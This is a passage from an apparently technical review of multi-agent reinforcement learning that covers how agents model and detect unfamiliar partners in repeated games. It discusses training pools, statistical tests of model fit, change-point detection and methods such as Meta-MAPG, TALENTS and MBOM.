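With these payoffs, a player can average 1.25 only if its partner averages 0.5 or less. The PPI newcomer earned slightly less than it would have from full cooperation, but still earned more than the frozen agent. Each frozen agent was trained with the same algorithm as the newcomer it faced, so the A2C newcomer may have been a better exploiter or may have had an easier target.

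The newcomer differs from every partner in the frozen agent's pool because it can use the whole history of play. A memory-one partner cooperates with the same probability after a given outcome, whether in round 5 or round 95. The newcomer can cooperate for a while, defect, and time its next defection by how the frozen agent reacted. It had also trained over many games against this particular agent, whereas the researchers had drawn the memory-one partners at random. The researchers suggest that the A2C newcomer had learned a complex adversarial strategy, while PPI's extortion looked more regular.

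Some of this weakness would remain even if the pool contained the extortioner. A memory-one partner might, for example, cooperate with probability 0.8 after the agent cooperates and always defect after the agent defects. The agent loses 1 point by cooperating but gains an average of 1.6 points in the next round, so its best response is to keep cooperating. It then earns an average of 0.6 points a round while the partner earns 1.2. Even an agent that identified this partner perfectly would accept the unequal payoffs, and training against more partners like it would only teach the agent to accept them sooner.

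Weis and colleagues argue that this vulnerability drives the cooperation seen in the mixed pool. A learner can earn more by extorting an adaptive partner than through mutual defection, so it moves away from constant defection. When the researchers trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and the weight updates reinforced this. In the mixed pool, the memory-one partners keep the learners adaptive, and therefore open to extortion. The process was less stable with A2C, where pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first but could later return to mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

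### Adding partners that change

Adding partners that change during the game can address the persistent defection in Example B. There, the agent reached odds of 729 to 1 for "defector" and stopped learning, because both of its types predict the same behaviour after it defects. Now suppose the agent believes that its partner may switch from one type to the other with probability 0.01 in each round. If b is its current belief in "reciprocator", then after a round that provides no evidence its belief becomes

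0.99b + 0.01(1 − b)

The belief rises because there is a small chance that a defector has become a reciprocator. In the table, the value of another try is this belief multiplied by the average gain from finding a reciprocator, allowing for the chance that the partner later switches back. Trying means giving up 1 point.

| Rounds without evidence | Belief in "reciprocator" | Value of another try, in points |
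|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% (1 in 730) | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.3% | 3.2 |

Trying to cooperate again is clearly worthwhile after ten rounds, and the agent would do so after three. It would start cooperating again in round 7, while the partner was still cooperating unconditionally, and continue after the partner began copying its moves in round 14. It would earn about 98 points over the whole game instead of 18. It would lose 2 points in the first two rounds, gain 6 by defecting against a cooperating partner in rounds 4 to 6, and gain about 94 from mutual cooperation afterwards.

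If a partner really does always defect, the same belief would lead the agent to test that partner every few rounds and lose between 20 and 30 points over the game, whereas the original agent would lose only 2. A designer who adds changing partners to a pool therefore has to judge how often real partners change.

A trained network may tolerate some changes that were absent from its training, as Charakorn and colleagues found when they swapped partners in the middle of an episode. To speed up adaptation after a swap, they suggest adding a change-point detector, an algorithm that estimates when the partner's behaviour has changed and could trigger a reset of the network's memory.

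The lever and speaker-listener games made a change of partner easy to notice, because the agent received its reward after every step and its old choices stopped earning points when the partner changed. In Example B, the original agent is still defecting when the partner starts copying its moves in round 14. Its points fall from 2 a round to 0, but they would also fall to 0 against a defector, so the agent can't tell from the fall that the partner would now return cooperation.

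### How many partners, and how different

Charakorn and colleagues also trained agents with 15, 30, 45 or 60 partners for the same total number of steps. Agents that had trained with more partners did better with unseen ones.

A large pool was not enough if its members were too alike. In another experiment, the researchers again used 60 training partners but chose them from one part of the range of behaviour. In the lever game, for example, they treated two partners as similar if they pulled the levers in the same cycle from different starting points. The agents' scores with unseen partners dropped significantly in both games, but their training scores did not fall, so a designer could not have detected the problem from training scores alone.

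Training with simple scripted partners carried over to some partners of a different kind. Charakorn and colleagues trained pairs of reinforcement learners together without meta-learning. In the lever game, these learners averaged 48.75 out of 50 with their training partners, but only 13.80 with partners from other training runs. The meta-learned agent had never trained with a learned partner, yet it averaged 32.62 with these learners, close to its 35.03 with unseen scripted partners. In the speaker-listener game, its average fell further, from 34.94 with unseen scripted partners to 25.63 with learners. Learners in the lever game may have resembled the scripted partners because the rules push any successful pair towards a regular order.

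Researchers can script every possible partner in a game with five levers, but in larger games they have to get partners another way. In *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) generated partners through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. They saved agents at three levels of skill, from untrained to fully trained. One network learned to predict a partner's skill from its behaviour, and a second learned how to act with a partner of known skill. During testing, the second network received the first one's prediction instead of the true skill level.

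Keurulainen and colleagues tested the agent on a task where players collect targets together on a grid, with partners from a separate population that it had not met in training. It performed well compared with an optimal policy, and better than a single recurrent network trained to do both jobs. Training with true labels did no harm here, although labels led to defection in the experiment by Weis and colleagues. The players shared one reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

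Keurulainen and colleagues also used a smaller game in which an uncertain agent could choose a safe action. Four of the five actions earned between 0.4 and 1 point if they matched the partner's action and lost points otherwise. The fifth never lost points but earned at most 0.2. Training with a varied pool of partners can teach an agent to choose such a safe action when its partner could be any of several familiar types. It gives the agent no such practice with a partner that resembles a familiar type but isn't one.

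### Partners that learn between games

A training pool can also contain partners that update their own policies. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Meta-MAPG, a method for this case. A Meta-MAPG agent adapts by changing its weights between batches of games, so it is not a meta-learned agent in the sense used here. The paper's results still show whether training with learning partners helps an agent play with new ones.

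Meta-MAPG trains the agent's starting policy for the whole series of updates that follow. It accounts for how the starting policy affects the agent's current rewards, the agent's later learning and its partner's later learning. An earlier method, Meta-PG, leaves out the effect on the partner's learning.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Kim and colleagues created 480 starting policies for partners. Cooperative partners cooperated with a probability between 0.5 and 1 in every situation, and defecting partners with a probability between 0 and 0.5. They used 400 of the policies for training and kept 40 for testing. Agents trained with Meta-PG and the other comparison methods began by defecting, and their partners soon learned to defect too. The Meta-MAPG agent began by cooperating and later took advantage of its partner, which earned it more overall.

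Kim and colleagues then tested the two methods with starting policies from a different distribution. The scores are total rewards over the series of updates.

| Method | Partners from the training distribution | Partners from a different distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-MAPG | 13.77 | 11.12 |
| Meta-PG | 6.13 | 7.60 |

Meta-MAPG stayed ahead with the new partners, but its score fell by 19 per cent. Meta-PG's score rose, so the new partners were not simply harder to earn points from, and some of the fall may come from Meta-MAPG's dependence on its training partners. The test was also mild. The new partners' starting policies overlapped less with those used in training but had the same form, and the partners still learned by the same kind of rule.

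In another experiment, Kim and colleagues left a clear gap between training and test partners. Two agents controlled the front and back legs of a simulated robot and shared a reward for running to the right, but the partner had previously learned to run to the left. They trained the agent with partners saved during the first 300 rounds of that earlier learning and tested it with partners saved between rounds 475 and 500. Meta-MAPG and Meta-PG both did better than two methods without meta-learning, so their training carried over to partners with more practice at the wrong skill. However, these partners shared the agent's goal.

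### A prior that includes every computable partner

The logical limit of wider training is a pool that contains every possible partner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies an ideal agent of this kind. It builds on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that gives a positive prior probability to every environment a computer program could produce. Shorter programs get higher priors. If the shortest program for a partner's behaviour is K bits long, that behaviour's prior is roughly 2⁻ᴷ.

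The agent's predictions eventually become accurate because the true partner always has some prior probability. This holds even if the partner learns or changes during the game, because a program can describe those changes too. The agent's total prediction error is at most proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by the true partner's prior. A partner that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 1 in 10³⁰, but the natural logarithm of 10³⁰ is only about 69.

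Problems arise when the partner is an equally capable agent. An agent that plans perfectly over all computable partners is not itself computable, so its list of possible partners does not include itself. Meulemans and colleagues show how ordinary lists can have a similar problem. Suppose player 1's best policy is missing from player 2's list. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, which may change player 2's best policy to one missing from player 1's list. Adding that policy may change player 1's best policy again. The process ends only with a list that already contains the best policies of the players who use it.

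Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a list exists if programs can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary computer could. A program can use the oracle to check whether the agent's predictor gives the next piece of the history a probability above some value. The predictor averages over all programs that can consult the same oracle. In this version, the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The proof shows that two powerful agents can consistently include each other in their beliefs, but it does not give a method for training them. Weis and colleagues present PPI as a practical approximation to such agents, using a small network trained on a limited number of games.

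Even with this ideal prior, an agent may not escape frozen evidence, because the convergence result covers only what happens under the agent's actual policy.

The prior also favours worlds in which the agent's partner resembles it, because a world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this preference can help similar agents cooperate, because each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. An agent whose partner works differently would need evidence to overcome the preference.

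### Partners built to exploit the agent

A finite pool can't contain every rule, even in a simple game. Among rules that always give the same response to the same recent history, there are 16 based on the previous round, 65,536 based on the last two, and about 18 billion billion based on the last three. A network may handle many of the missing rules by generalising from similar ones. A partner designed after the agent's training has finished is a harder problem, because its designer can search for whatever the pool didn't cover, as the newcomer's training did in the experiment with the frozen agent.

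Supporters of wider training can reply that the designer should then add the newcomer to the pool, train the agent against it, look for another exploiter and repeat the process. A mixed pool already does some of this automatically, because the other learners keep searching for ways to earn more from the agent. PPI also keeps the games from earlier phases, so new partners do not completely replace old ones in its training data.

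Repeated training has the same circular problem that Meulemans and colleagues describe for lists, because each addition changes the agent, and the changed agent may have new weaknesses. Weis and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, PPI has at least one resting point, where no small change to any agent's network would improve its predictions of the games those agents play. The proof does not show that training will reach such a point, or that an outsider could not exploit the agents there.

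The risk of extortion is greater when outsiders can practise against the same trained agent as often as they like. The newcomer played many games against a frozen copy before it reached its final strategy, but a stranger who meets the agent for a single game of 100 rounds can't do this. To test directly whether the wider pool makes an agent harder to extort, researchers could freeze an agent from the finished mixed pool and train a newcomer against it. Weis and colleagues ran that test only on agents that had trained solely with memory-one partners, so their results leave the question open.

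## The case for testing whether any known type fits

However wide a training pool is, some partners will fall outside it, and the agent can't tell from its posterior when this happens. The second remedy for misidentification is to give the agent a test that can reject every type on its list.

The argument depends on the difference between relative and absolute fit. A type has good relative fit if it explains the partner's moves better than the other types do, and good absolute fit if the partner's moves look like ones that type would produce. A posterior measures only relative fit, which is why the agent in Example A becomes nearly certain of a type that fits badly.

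An agent can measure absolute fit without knowing what else the partner might be. Because a type fully specifies how a partner acts, the agent can simulate how a partner of that type would have played and compare that with what its actual partner did. This test needs only the types the agent already has, whereas wider training requires the designer to produce something like the unfamiliar partner in advance. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps rejecting its types could form new ones or fall back on a default plan.

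### Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test

Statisticians call this kind of check model criticism, but their methods usually assume independent observations from one fixed distribution, whereas a partner's moves depend on the history of play. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey by Albrecht and Stone, describes earlier agents that compared a model's predicted action probabilities with the partner's average action frequencies over a recent window. These averages can mislead when the model's predictions change every round, and the designer still has to decide how much mismatch to accept.

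*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a test designed to deal with both problems.

1. The agent chooses a hypothesis about its partner. This can be a single type, or all the types mixed in proportion to their posterior probabilities.
2. After each round, the agent records the partner's move. It also draws a move from the hypothesis, given the same history, and so builds up an artificial record of how such a partner might have played.
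3. It scores both records and calculates the difference.
4. It draws N more artificial records and compares each with the first one. These differences show how much the result would vary by chance if the hypothesis were true. The agent fits a curve to them.
5. It divides the height of the curve at the real difference by the height of the curve's peak. If the result, which serves as the p-value, is below 0.01, the agent rejects the hypothesis.

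In symbols, the difference after t rounds is

T = (1/t) Σ_τ Σ_k w_k [z_k(a₁…a_τ) − z_k(â₁…â_τ)]

where a is the partner's record, â is the first artificial record, each z_k is a score function and w_k is its weight. The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that T eventually follows an ordinary normal distribution, but in the early rounds its distribution can be very lopsided.

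A score function should be consistent, which means that if the hypothesis is true, no other hypothesis scores higher on average. The researchers used three:

- **z₁** divides the probability that the hypothesis gave to the partner's move by the probability of the most likely move.
- **z₂** measures how close the probability of the partner's move was to the probabilities of moves drawn from the hypothesis.
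- **z₃** compares how often the partner chose each action with the average frequency that the hypothesis predicted.

The first experiments used partners that ignored the other player and drew each move from a new random distribution. There were 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, half with the correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the share of steps at which the test gave the right answer was often close to 100 per cent, even with 20 actions to choose from. With z₃ alone, the test rarely rejected wrong hypotheses, because any two of these random partners have the same long-run frequencies. Fifty artificial records were enough, and each update took less than 10 milliseconds.

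We can learn little about short games from these averages. The first 100 steps make up only 1 per cent of each interaction, so a test could fail to reject a wrong hypothesis throughout those steps and still be right 99 per cent of the time.

The test did worse with partners that responded to the other player. The researchers ran it in 78 two-player games with three families of partner: leader, follower and trigger strategies; decision trees; and neural networks. Whichever scores it used, the test was generally good at accepting correct hypotheses but had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones, because it has no evidence about situations that the agent's own moves never create. If the agent never defects, for example, the test has no grounds for rejecting a hypothesis that is wrong only about how the partner responds to defection.

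When the researchers made the focal player move at random, accuracy improved significantly, especially for decision trees. It stayed relatively low for neural networks, partly because two different networks could give almost the same probabilities.

### The test on Example A

We can follow the test by hand if we use a simpler score, the surprise of a move. This is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability of that move under the type. While the agent in Example A cooperates, a reciprocator cooperates with probability 0.9, a surprise of 0.105 nats, and defects with probability 0.1, a surprise of 2.303 nats. A real reciprocator would therefore average 0.325 nats a round, with a standard deviation of 0.659. The actual partner defects 40 per cent of the time and averages 0.984 nats.

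The gap between the two averages is 0.659, exactly one standard deviation for a single round. Over n rounds the standard error of the average is 0.659/√n, so the expected gap is √n standard errors, or three after nine rounds. On a normal curve, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's rule rejects a hypothesis when the gap is just over three standard errors. The expected gap reaches that threshold in the tenth round.

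When a partner fits none of the known types, the posterior usually still favours one of them. Suppose the partner cooperates five times and defects four times in the first nine rounds. The odds are then 9 to 1 for "reciprocator", but a reciprocator would defect four or more times in only 0.8 per cent of games. A defector would cooperate five or more times in less than 0.1 per cent, so the agent can reject both types at the 0.01 level.

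The partner's moves are random, so strong evidence that it is not a reciprocator will not always appear this soon. The table shows the chance that a single test of the number of defections, at the 0.01 level, would reject "reciprocator".

| Rounds played | Defections needed to reject | Chance that the partner has defected this often |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 32% |
| 9 | 4 | 52% |
| 20 | 7 | 75% |
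| 30 | 8 | 96% |
| 50 | 11 | 99.8% |

In a five-round game, the test would miss this partner about two times in three. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) describes a similar theoretical limit. Its players test whether their beliefs about their opponents are accurate to within a set distance. The proof guarantees that players will rarely reject an accurate belief or keep an inaccurate one, but this guarantee holds only when the number of observations exceeds a threshold.

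### The test on Example B

In Example B, the odds stay at 729 to 1 for "defector" while the partner cooperates ten times in a row, because both types give each of those moves a probability of 0.1. A test of absolute fit measures how improbable the moves are under each type separately. By round 3 the agent can reject "reciprocator", since a real one would defect in all of the first three rounds only once in 1,000 games. "Defector" explains those rounds well, but it fails after round 7, when the partner has cooperated four times, which a real defector would do in about 0.3 per cent of games. The agent has then rejected every type on its list well before round 14, when the partner starts to copy its moves.

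The agent has to act on the test's result promptly, because later rounds can reverse it. Suppose the agent keeps defecting and tests the whole history after every round. From round 14 the partner defects each time, as a defector would, so its ten cooperative moves make up a shrinking share of the record. In round 44 the test stops rejecting "defector". By round 100, the partner's ten cooperative moves exactly match the average for a real defector.

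A count of an opponent's moves ignores their order, so ten cooperative moves in a row look the same as ten scattered ones. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) checks both counts and order to test whether an opponent is following a given strategy. It uses a chi-squared test to compare the number of times the opponent chose each action with the expected number, and a runs test to check whether successive moves look independent. It rejects the strategy if either test rejects it at half the overall significance level.

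### False alarms and harmless errors

A single test at the 0.01 level wrongly rejects a correct type in at most 1 per cent of games. Testing after every round makes a wrong rejection more likely. If an agent cooperates with a real reciprocator for 100 rounds and checks the number of defections after each one, it will wrongly reject "reciprocator" at some point in about 5 per cent of games.

A designer can reduce false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0001 for each of 100 rounds. But the test would then need 11 defections instead of 8 in the first 30 rounds to reject in Example A, and the chance of the partner defecting that often falls from 96 to 71 per cent. Waiting for several rejections in a row also reduces false alarms, but adds further delay.

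Correctly rejecting a type sometimes doesn't help the agent. If a partner copies the agent's moves without ever making a mistake, the best response is the same as for the reciprocator on the list. But the listed reciprocator makes occasional mistakes, and has only a 1 per cent chance of playing 44 rounds against a cooperator without defecting. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test also counts unusually good scores as evidence against a type, so it would eventually reject the reciprocator even though that type was leading the agent to the right choice. Accepting any belief within a set distance of the truth, as in the test with episodic observations, reduces this problem. The right distance depends on the game, because a small error in the probabilities can sometimes change the best response.

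A designer could instead allow for more noise in each type, at the risk of accepting a partner that doesn't fit it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports this problem with robots that learn what people want from demonstrations and corrections. The robots estimated how well their hypotheses explained a person's input, which helped them recognise input they couldn't explain. But even when all of a robot's hypotheses were wrong, one could still explain the input fairly well, and the robot could mistake its error for slight noise.

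### Partners that seem familiar until it matters

Adding a type to the list can also keep the test from detecting an unfamiliar partner. Suppose the list in Example A includes a strict reciprocator that cooperates with probability 0.6 after the agent cooperates and always defects after the agent defects. While the agent cooperates, this type predicts the partner perfectly, so even a long game provides no evidence against it. The best response to a strict reciprocator is to keep cooperating, which earns an average of 0.2 points a round, but defecting against the actual partner would earn 1.2.

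The agent could distinguish the two by defecting a few times, but it would lose reward if the partner were a grim reciprocator. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy note that methods that actively explore a partner's behaviour also need much more computation and restrict the kinds of hypothesis an agent can use.

A partner may also behave normally for most of the game and then change. If it plays exactly like a reciprocator for 80 rounds and then always defects, no test can detect the difference before round 81. After that, the earlier rounds delay detection if the test includes them. If the partner has defected eight times by round 80, the average for a reciprocator, a test of the whole history at the 0.01 level needs nine more defections to reject the reciprocator type. A test of only the last ten rounds needs five defections, but such a short window is worse at detecting the partner in Example A.

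### Detecting a change of policy

Change-point detection lets an agent discard evidence from before its partner changed. Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, tested it in a game where two predators had to capture the same prey. The teammate's type was the prey it was chasing, which could change during the game.

At each step, the detector used a table showing how probable the teammate's recent moves were under each type. When the teammate switched types, the high probabilities moved from one row of the table to another. A convolutional neural network, often used to recognise images, learned to spot this pattern and identify the old and new types. The agent then reset its posterior and used only the moves made after the switch.

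The detector was right 88 per cent of the time with a window of 20 steps. Accuracy fell to 72 per cent with 16 steps, 53 per cent with 14 and 22 per cent with 10. The team took longer to finish with the two shortest windows than it did without a detector. The detector places a change at the middle of its window, so even the most accurate version found it about ten steps late.

Ravula and colleagues assume that the new type is on the list. With six types, the network chooses among 31 answers: no change, or one of 30 switches from one known type to another. No answer covers a switch to an unknown type. In round 4 of Example B, the probability of the partner's move falls from 0.9 to 0.1 under "defector" but stays at 0.1 under "reciprocator". This pattern does not match a switch from one of these types to the other.

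Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, use a running error that gradually forgets old evidence. Their method, OPS-DeMo, keeps a separate total for every policy on the list. After each move, it adds 1 minus the probability that the policy gave to that move, then subtracts

d = α e_f + (1 − α) e_n

Here e_f is the error expected if the partner is following the policy, e_n is the error expected if it is choosing at random, and α sets how strict the test is. The total always stays between zero and a fixed threshold. If the total for the agent's currently assumed policy reaches the threshold, the agent switches to the policy with the lowest total and halves that total.

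In Example A, with α at 0.9, the total for "reciprocator" would fall by an average of 0.032 a round against a real reciprocator. Against the actual partner, it rises by 0.208, and the total for "defector" rises by 0.368. Both totals therefore reach the threshold, which is good evidence that neither type fits. But OPS-DeMo cannot reject both types, so it would halve one total and continue until that total reached the threshold again.

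Mridul and colleagues tested the method with a partner that switched between two known policies every 100 steps. A stricter setting detected switches sooner, though they warn that it may also cause false alarms. Their agent averaged 90.0 points an episode, compared with 60.1 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning without a model of its partner. They left detecting unforeseen policies to future work.

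*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) included an opponent that switched to an unknown strategy. In a soccer game, the algorithms Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ quickly detected the change. However, the opponent switched in the 200th episode, so the algorithms had far more experience of that opponent than an agent gets in a single short game.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. They trained a speaker and a listener to work together, changed the reward rule halfway through, and tried to detect the change from the rewards. Their own method, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), smooths the rewards and measures how sharply the smoothed values change. The figures are averages over three runs, except where noted.

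| Signal that the detector used | Delay, in episodes | Alarms before the change | Extra alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed rewards | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| PPR | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| Raw rewards | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) | 0 | 0 |

This experiment changed the task, and the agents' policies were still learning throughout. A delay of 251 episodes may be acceptable in a training run of 40,000, but a method that slow would be useless with a partner the agent meets only once.

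### Tracking a partner without a test

An agent can also follow changes in its partner without ever rejecting its list of known types. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with TALENTS, an agent for a cooperative cooking game. TALENTS groups training partners into clusters and gives each one a weight. After every move, it raises the weights of the clusters that predicted the move best, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and redistributes a small share equally among all the clusters so that no weight gets too close to zero.

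When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, the full version of TALENTS adapted, but a version without the sharing step stayed committed to the old partner's strategy, and its reward fell. In a study with human partners, the full version scored significantly higher than two other agents.

These results suggest that a test may be unnecessary when a response to a similar partner works well enough. Li and colleagues argue that when a partner uses a completely new strategy, TALENTS should do no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. In a game with shared rewards, this may be a small loss. In Example A, the closest type is the reciprocator, and the agent loses 1 point a round by responding to that type.

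TALENTS already calculates most of what a test would need. For each cluster, it computes a loss that measures how unlikely the partner's move was under that cluster's predictions. If the losses for all the clusters rise by the same amount, the increase has no effect on the weights after they are rescaled. The agent could test whether any cluster fits by checking the size of the losses before rescaling the weights.

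### Networks without an explicit likelihood

A meta-learned agent may not output a probability for its partner's next move. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studies recurrent agents that develop a model of their partner without extra components or training objectives. Such a model can guide the agent's actions, but a designer can't test it directly the way an agent tests a written list of types.

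One solution is to add a prediction head, a separate output that predicts the partner's next move. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes earlier networks with related aims, including one from 2016 that learned to reconstruct an opponent's actions. The agent can compare the surprise of each move with the surprise expected from the head's predictions, as in the calculation for Example A. A fixed alarm level would work less well, because familiar partners that move randomly also produce a lot of surprise.

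A prediction head tests the network's predictions, not its choice of action. The head might adjust to an unfamiliar partner and predict it accurately while the rest of the network still responds as it would to a familiar one. Surprise would then fall even though the agent was still playing badly.

In *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had each robot in a simulated warehouse predict its next observation and send the prediction error to the other robots. The robots adapted well to unfamiliar environments, but the experiment did not test them with unfamiliar partners.

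A designer can train an ensemble of predictors on different samples of the same data and measure how far their predictions differ. They often disagree more in situations that were rare in training. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes this method among eight detectors of unfamiliar conditions, but cautions that disagreement alone is not a calibrated probability.

An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose ten networks learn to predict the two types in Example B. If they have learned well, they will all give cooperation a probability of 0.1 in rounds 4 to 13. But the partner cooperates in every one of those rounds, so the prediction error is large even though the networks agree.

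**Checks on amortised inference.** In amortised Bayesian inference, a network learns to turn data directly into a posterior, so it doesn't have to repeat the full calculation for each new case. If the data could not have come from any model used in training, the network may still return a confident posterior. One check compares the network's internal summary of the data with its summaries of many simulated cases. For a recurrent agent, the summary is the state of its memory, x, and a simple measure of how unusual it is would be the squared Mahalanobis distance:

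D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average memory state at the same point in training games, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how those states normally vary.

This check can fail when the network misidentifies its partner completely. Training encourages the network to remember differences that affect its reward but does little to preserve others. An unfamiliar partner may therefore put the network in the same memory state as a familiar one, and the distance will be small. The network's confidence is no more reliable. In *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents assigned unfamiliar tasks to the closest class from training, sometimes with strong confidence.

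Mittag and colleagues tested their eight detectors on a single agent landing a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors were accurate when the researchers altered the agent's observations or switched the conditions abruptly. Delayed observations and changes in how the environment responded to the agent's actions were harder to detect. An unfamiliar partner could be similarly hard to detect, because a partner is part of the agent's environment and an unfamiliar one responds differently to the agent's actions.

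## The case for forming new hypotheses during play

An agent that has rejected every type on its list still has to choose a move without knowing how its partner behaves. In Example A, the agent can reject both of its types after about ten rounds, and it might then start copying its partner's previous move, which is a reasonable reply to many partners. Against a partner that cooperates at random 60 per cent of the time, copying scores an average of 0.6 points a round, while defecting scores 1.2. Over the remaining 90 rounds, an agent that worked out how its partner behaves and defected would score an average of 54 points more than one that copied.

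This is the main argument for a third remedy, in which the agent builds a new description of its partner from what it observes during play. The designer doesn't have to produce similar partners before training, and the agent gets a way to respond to an unfamiliar partner as well as a warning that it has met one. Researchers have tried this in several ways, which differ in how far they let the agent depart from its original list of partner descriptions.

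### Adjusting a known type

The smallest change is to keep the list of types but let each type's parameters vary. In Albrecht and Stone's method, the agent keeps an estimate of each type's parameters. After each of its partner's moves, it chooses one or more types, looks for parameter values that explain the moves better, and updates the posterior as usual with the new values.

Updating every type after every move is the safest choice but also the slowest, because the agent has to run a type with a given parameter setting to learn what that setting does. Albrecht and Stone suggest two ways to choose which types to update. The agent can draw a type at random from its posterior, so that probable types are updated more often, or it can favour the types whose parameter estimates have recently changed most. In a simulated foraging task, agents that updated a single type after each move completed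 the task much more often than agents with random parameter values.

Some parameters also affect a type's memory. For example, if the type is a learning algorithm, its present behaviour depends on the learning rate it has used since the start of the game. To try a different rate, the agent may have to rerun the type on the whole history.

An adjustable parameter can correct the agent's play in Example A. Suppose the agent estimates the probability that the reciprocator copies its last move, instead of fixing it at 0.9. While the agent cooperates, the estimate falls towards 0.6, the partner's real rate of cooperation. At 0.6, cooperating raises the chance that the reciprocator cooperates next time only from 0.4 to 0.6. That is worth 0.4 points, less than the 1 point the agent gives up by cooperating, so the agent starts to defect. This is the best response, even though the agent is still wrong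 to think that the partner copies its moves.

The result depends on which parameters the designer left adjustable. If the type always defects after the agent defects, and only its reply to cooperation can vary, the estimate again settles at 0.6. The type then becomes the strict reciprocator described earlier, and the agent keeps cooperating. Albrecht and Stone assume that the partner's true type is on the list and that only its parameters are unknown. They also warn that the posterior can settle on a wrong type before the agent has corrected the parameters of the right one.

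### Simulating an opponent that improves

*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents MBOM, a method that lets the agent generate policies outside any predefined list. MBOM is meant for opponents that may be learning during play. A model fitted to such an opponent's past moves is always slightly out of date, so MBOM tries to predict how the opponent's policy will change as it learns.

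Before the game, the agent trains against a range of opponents and learns two models, one of how the game responds to the players' actions and one of how opponents act. During the game it repeats these steps:

1. It adjusts the opponent model to fit the moves that the real opponent has made. This is the level-0 policy.
2. It simulates the opponent trying many sequences of actions against the agent's current policy, and keeps the action that leads to the highest reward for the opponent.
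3. It adjusts a copy of the level-0 policy towards those actions, which gives a level-1 policy.
4. It simulates its own reply to the level-1 policy and the opponent's best answer to that reply, which gives a level-2 policy, and so on.

The agent then predicts the opponent's next action with a weighted mixture of the levels:

π_mix(a | s) = Σₘ αₘ πₘ(a | s)

Here πₘ is the level-m policy, s is the state of the game, and the weight αₘ depends on how well that level has explained the opponent's recent moves. The weights come from Bayes' rule, but the agent creates and revises the policies during play. Yu and colleagues report that MBOM outperformed the methods they compared it with, especially against opponents that were learning or were reasoning about the agent.

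At every level above 0, the agent assumes that the opponent is trying to increase its own reward, so the agent needs to know that reward. In games that are neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative, such as the prisoner's dilemma, Yu and colleagues assume that the agent can see its opponents' rewards while it collects its training experience.

The assumption also limits which kinds of partner the simulation can produce. Against an agent that always defects, a reward-seeking partner defects too, because it would lose 1 point by cooperating and gain nothing. The simulation would therefore not predict the partner in Example B, which cooperates for ten rounds with an agent that keeps defecting. Only the level-0 policy could follow that change, after seeing it happen.

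A simulation that covers only the current move will always predict defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating benefits a player only through the other player's later replies. Simulating further ahead increases computation exponentially and lets errors in the model of the game build up.

### Learning a response to an unknown strategy

Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+, the algorithms in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, make no assumption about what an unfamiliar opponent wants. Both start with a library of known strategies and a trained response to each. For Bayes-ToMoP, a win rate below a threshold over recent episodes indicates that none of its responses works, so it begins reinforcement learning against the new opponent. It also trains a network to imitate the opponent's observed moves, then simulates games between the new response and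 this imitation to estimate what the response usually earns. It adds the response and the imitation to its library.

In the soccer experiment, the library covered six strategies that approached the goal from different directions. After the opponent switched to a new starting square and a new direction, both algorithms eventually learned an optimal response. Bayes-Pepper, which can choose only among known strategies, did not recover. In the tests with neural networks, a variant called Deep BPR+ did best, because it started from what it had learned about similar strategies instead of from scratch.

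Bayes-ToMoP can also predict an opponent that is trying to identify the agent's strategy. It won 99.8 per cent of soccer games against such an opponent, while a method without this extra level of reasoning won 49.8 per cent. However, the opponent in that experiment chose only from strategies in the library.

Learning a response this way takes many episodes, and the opponent must keep its strategy fixed throughout, so the method doesn't suit a partner the agent meets only once.

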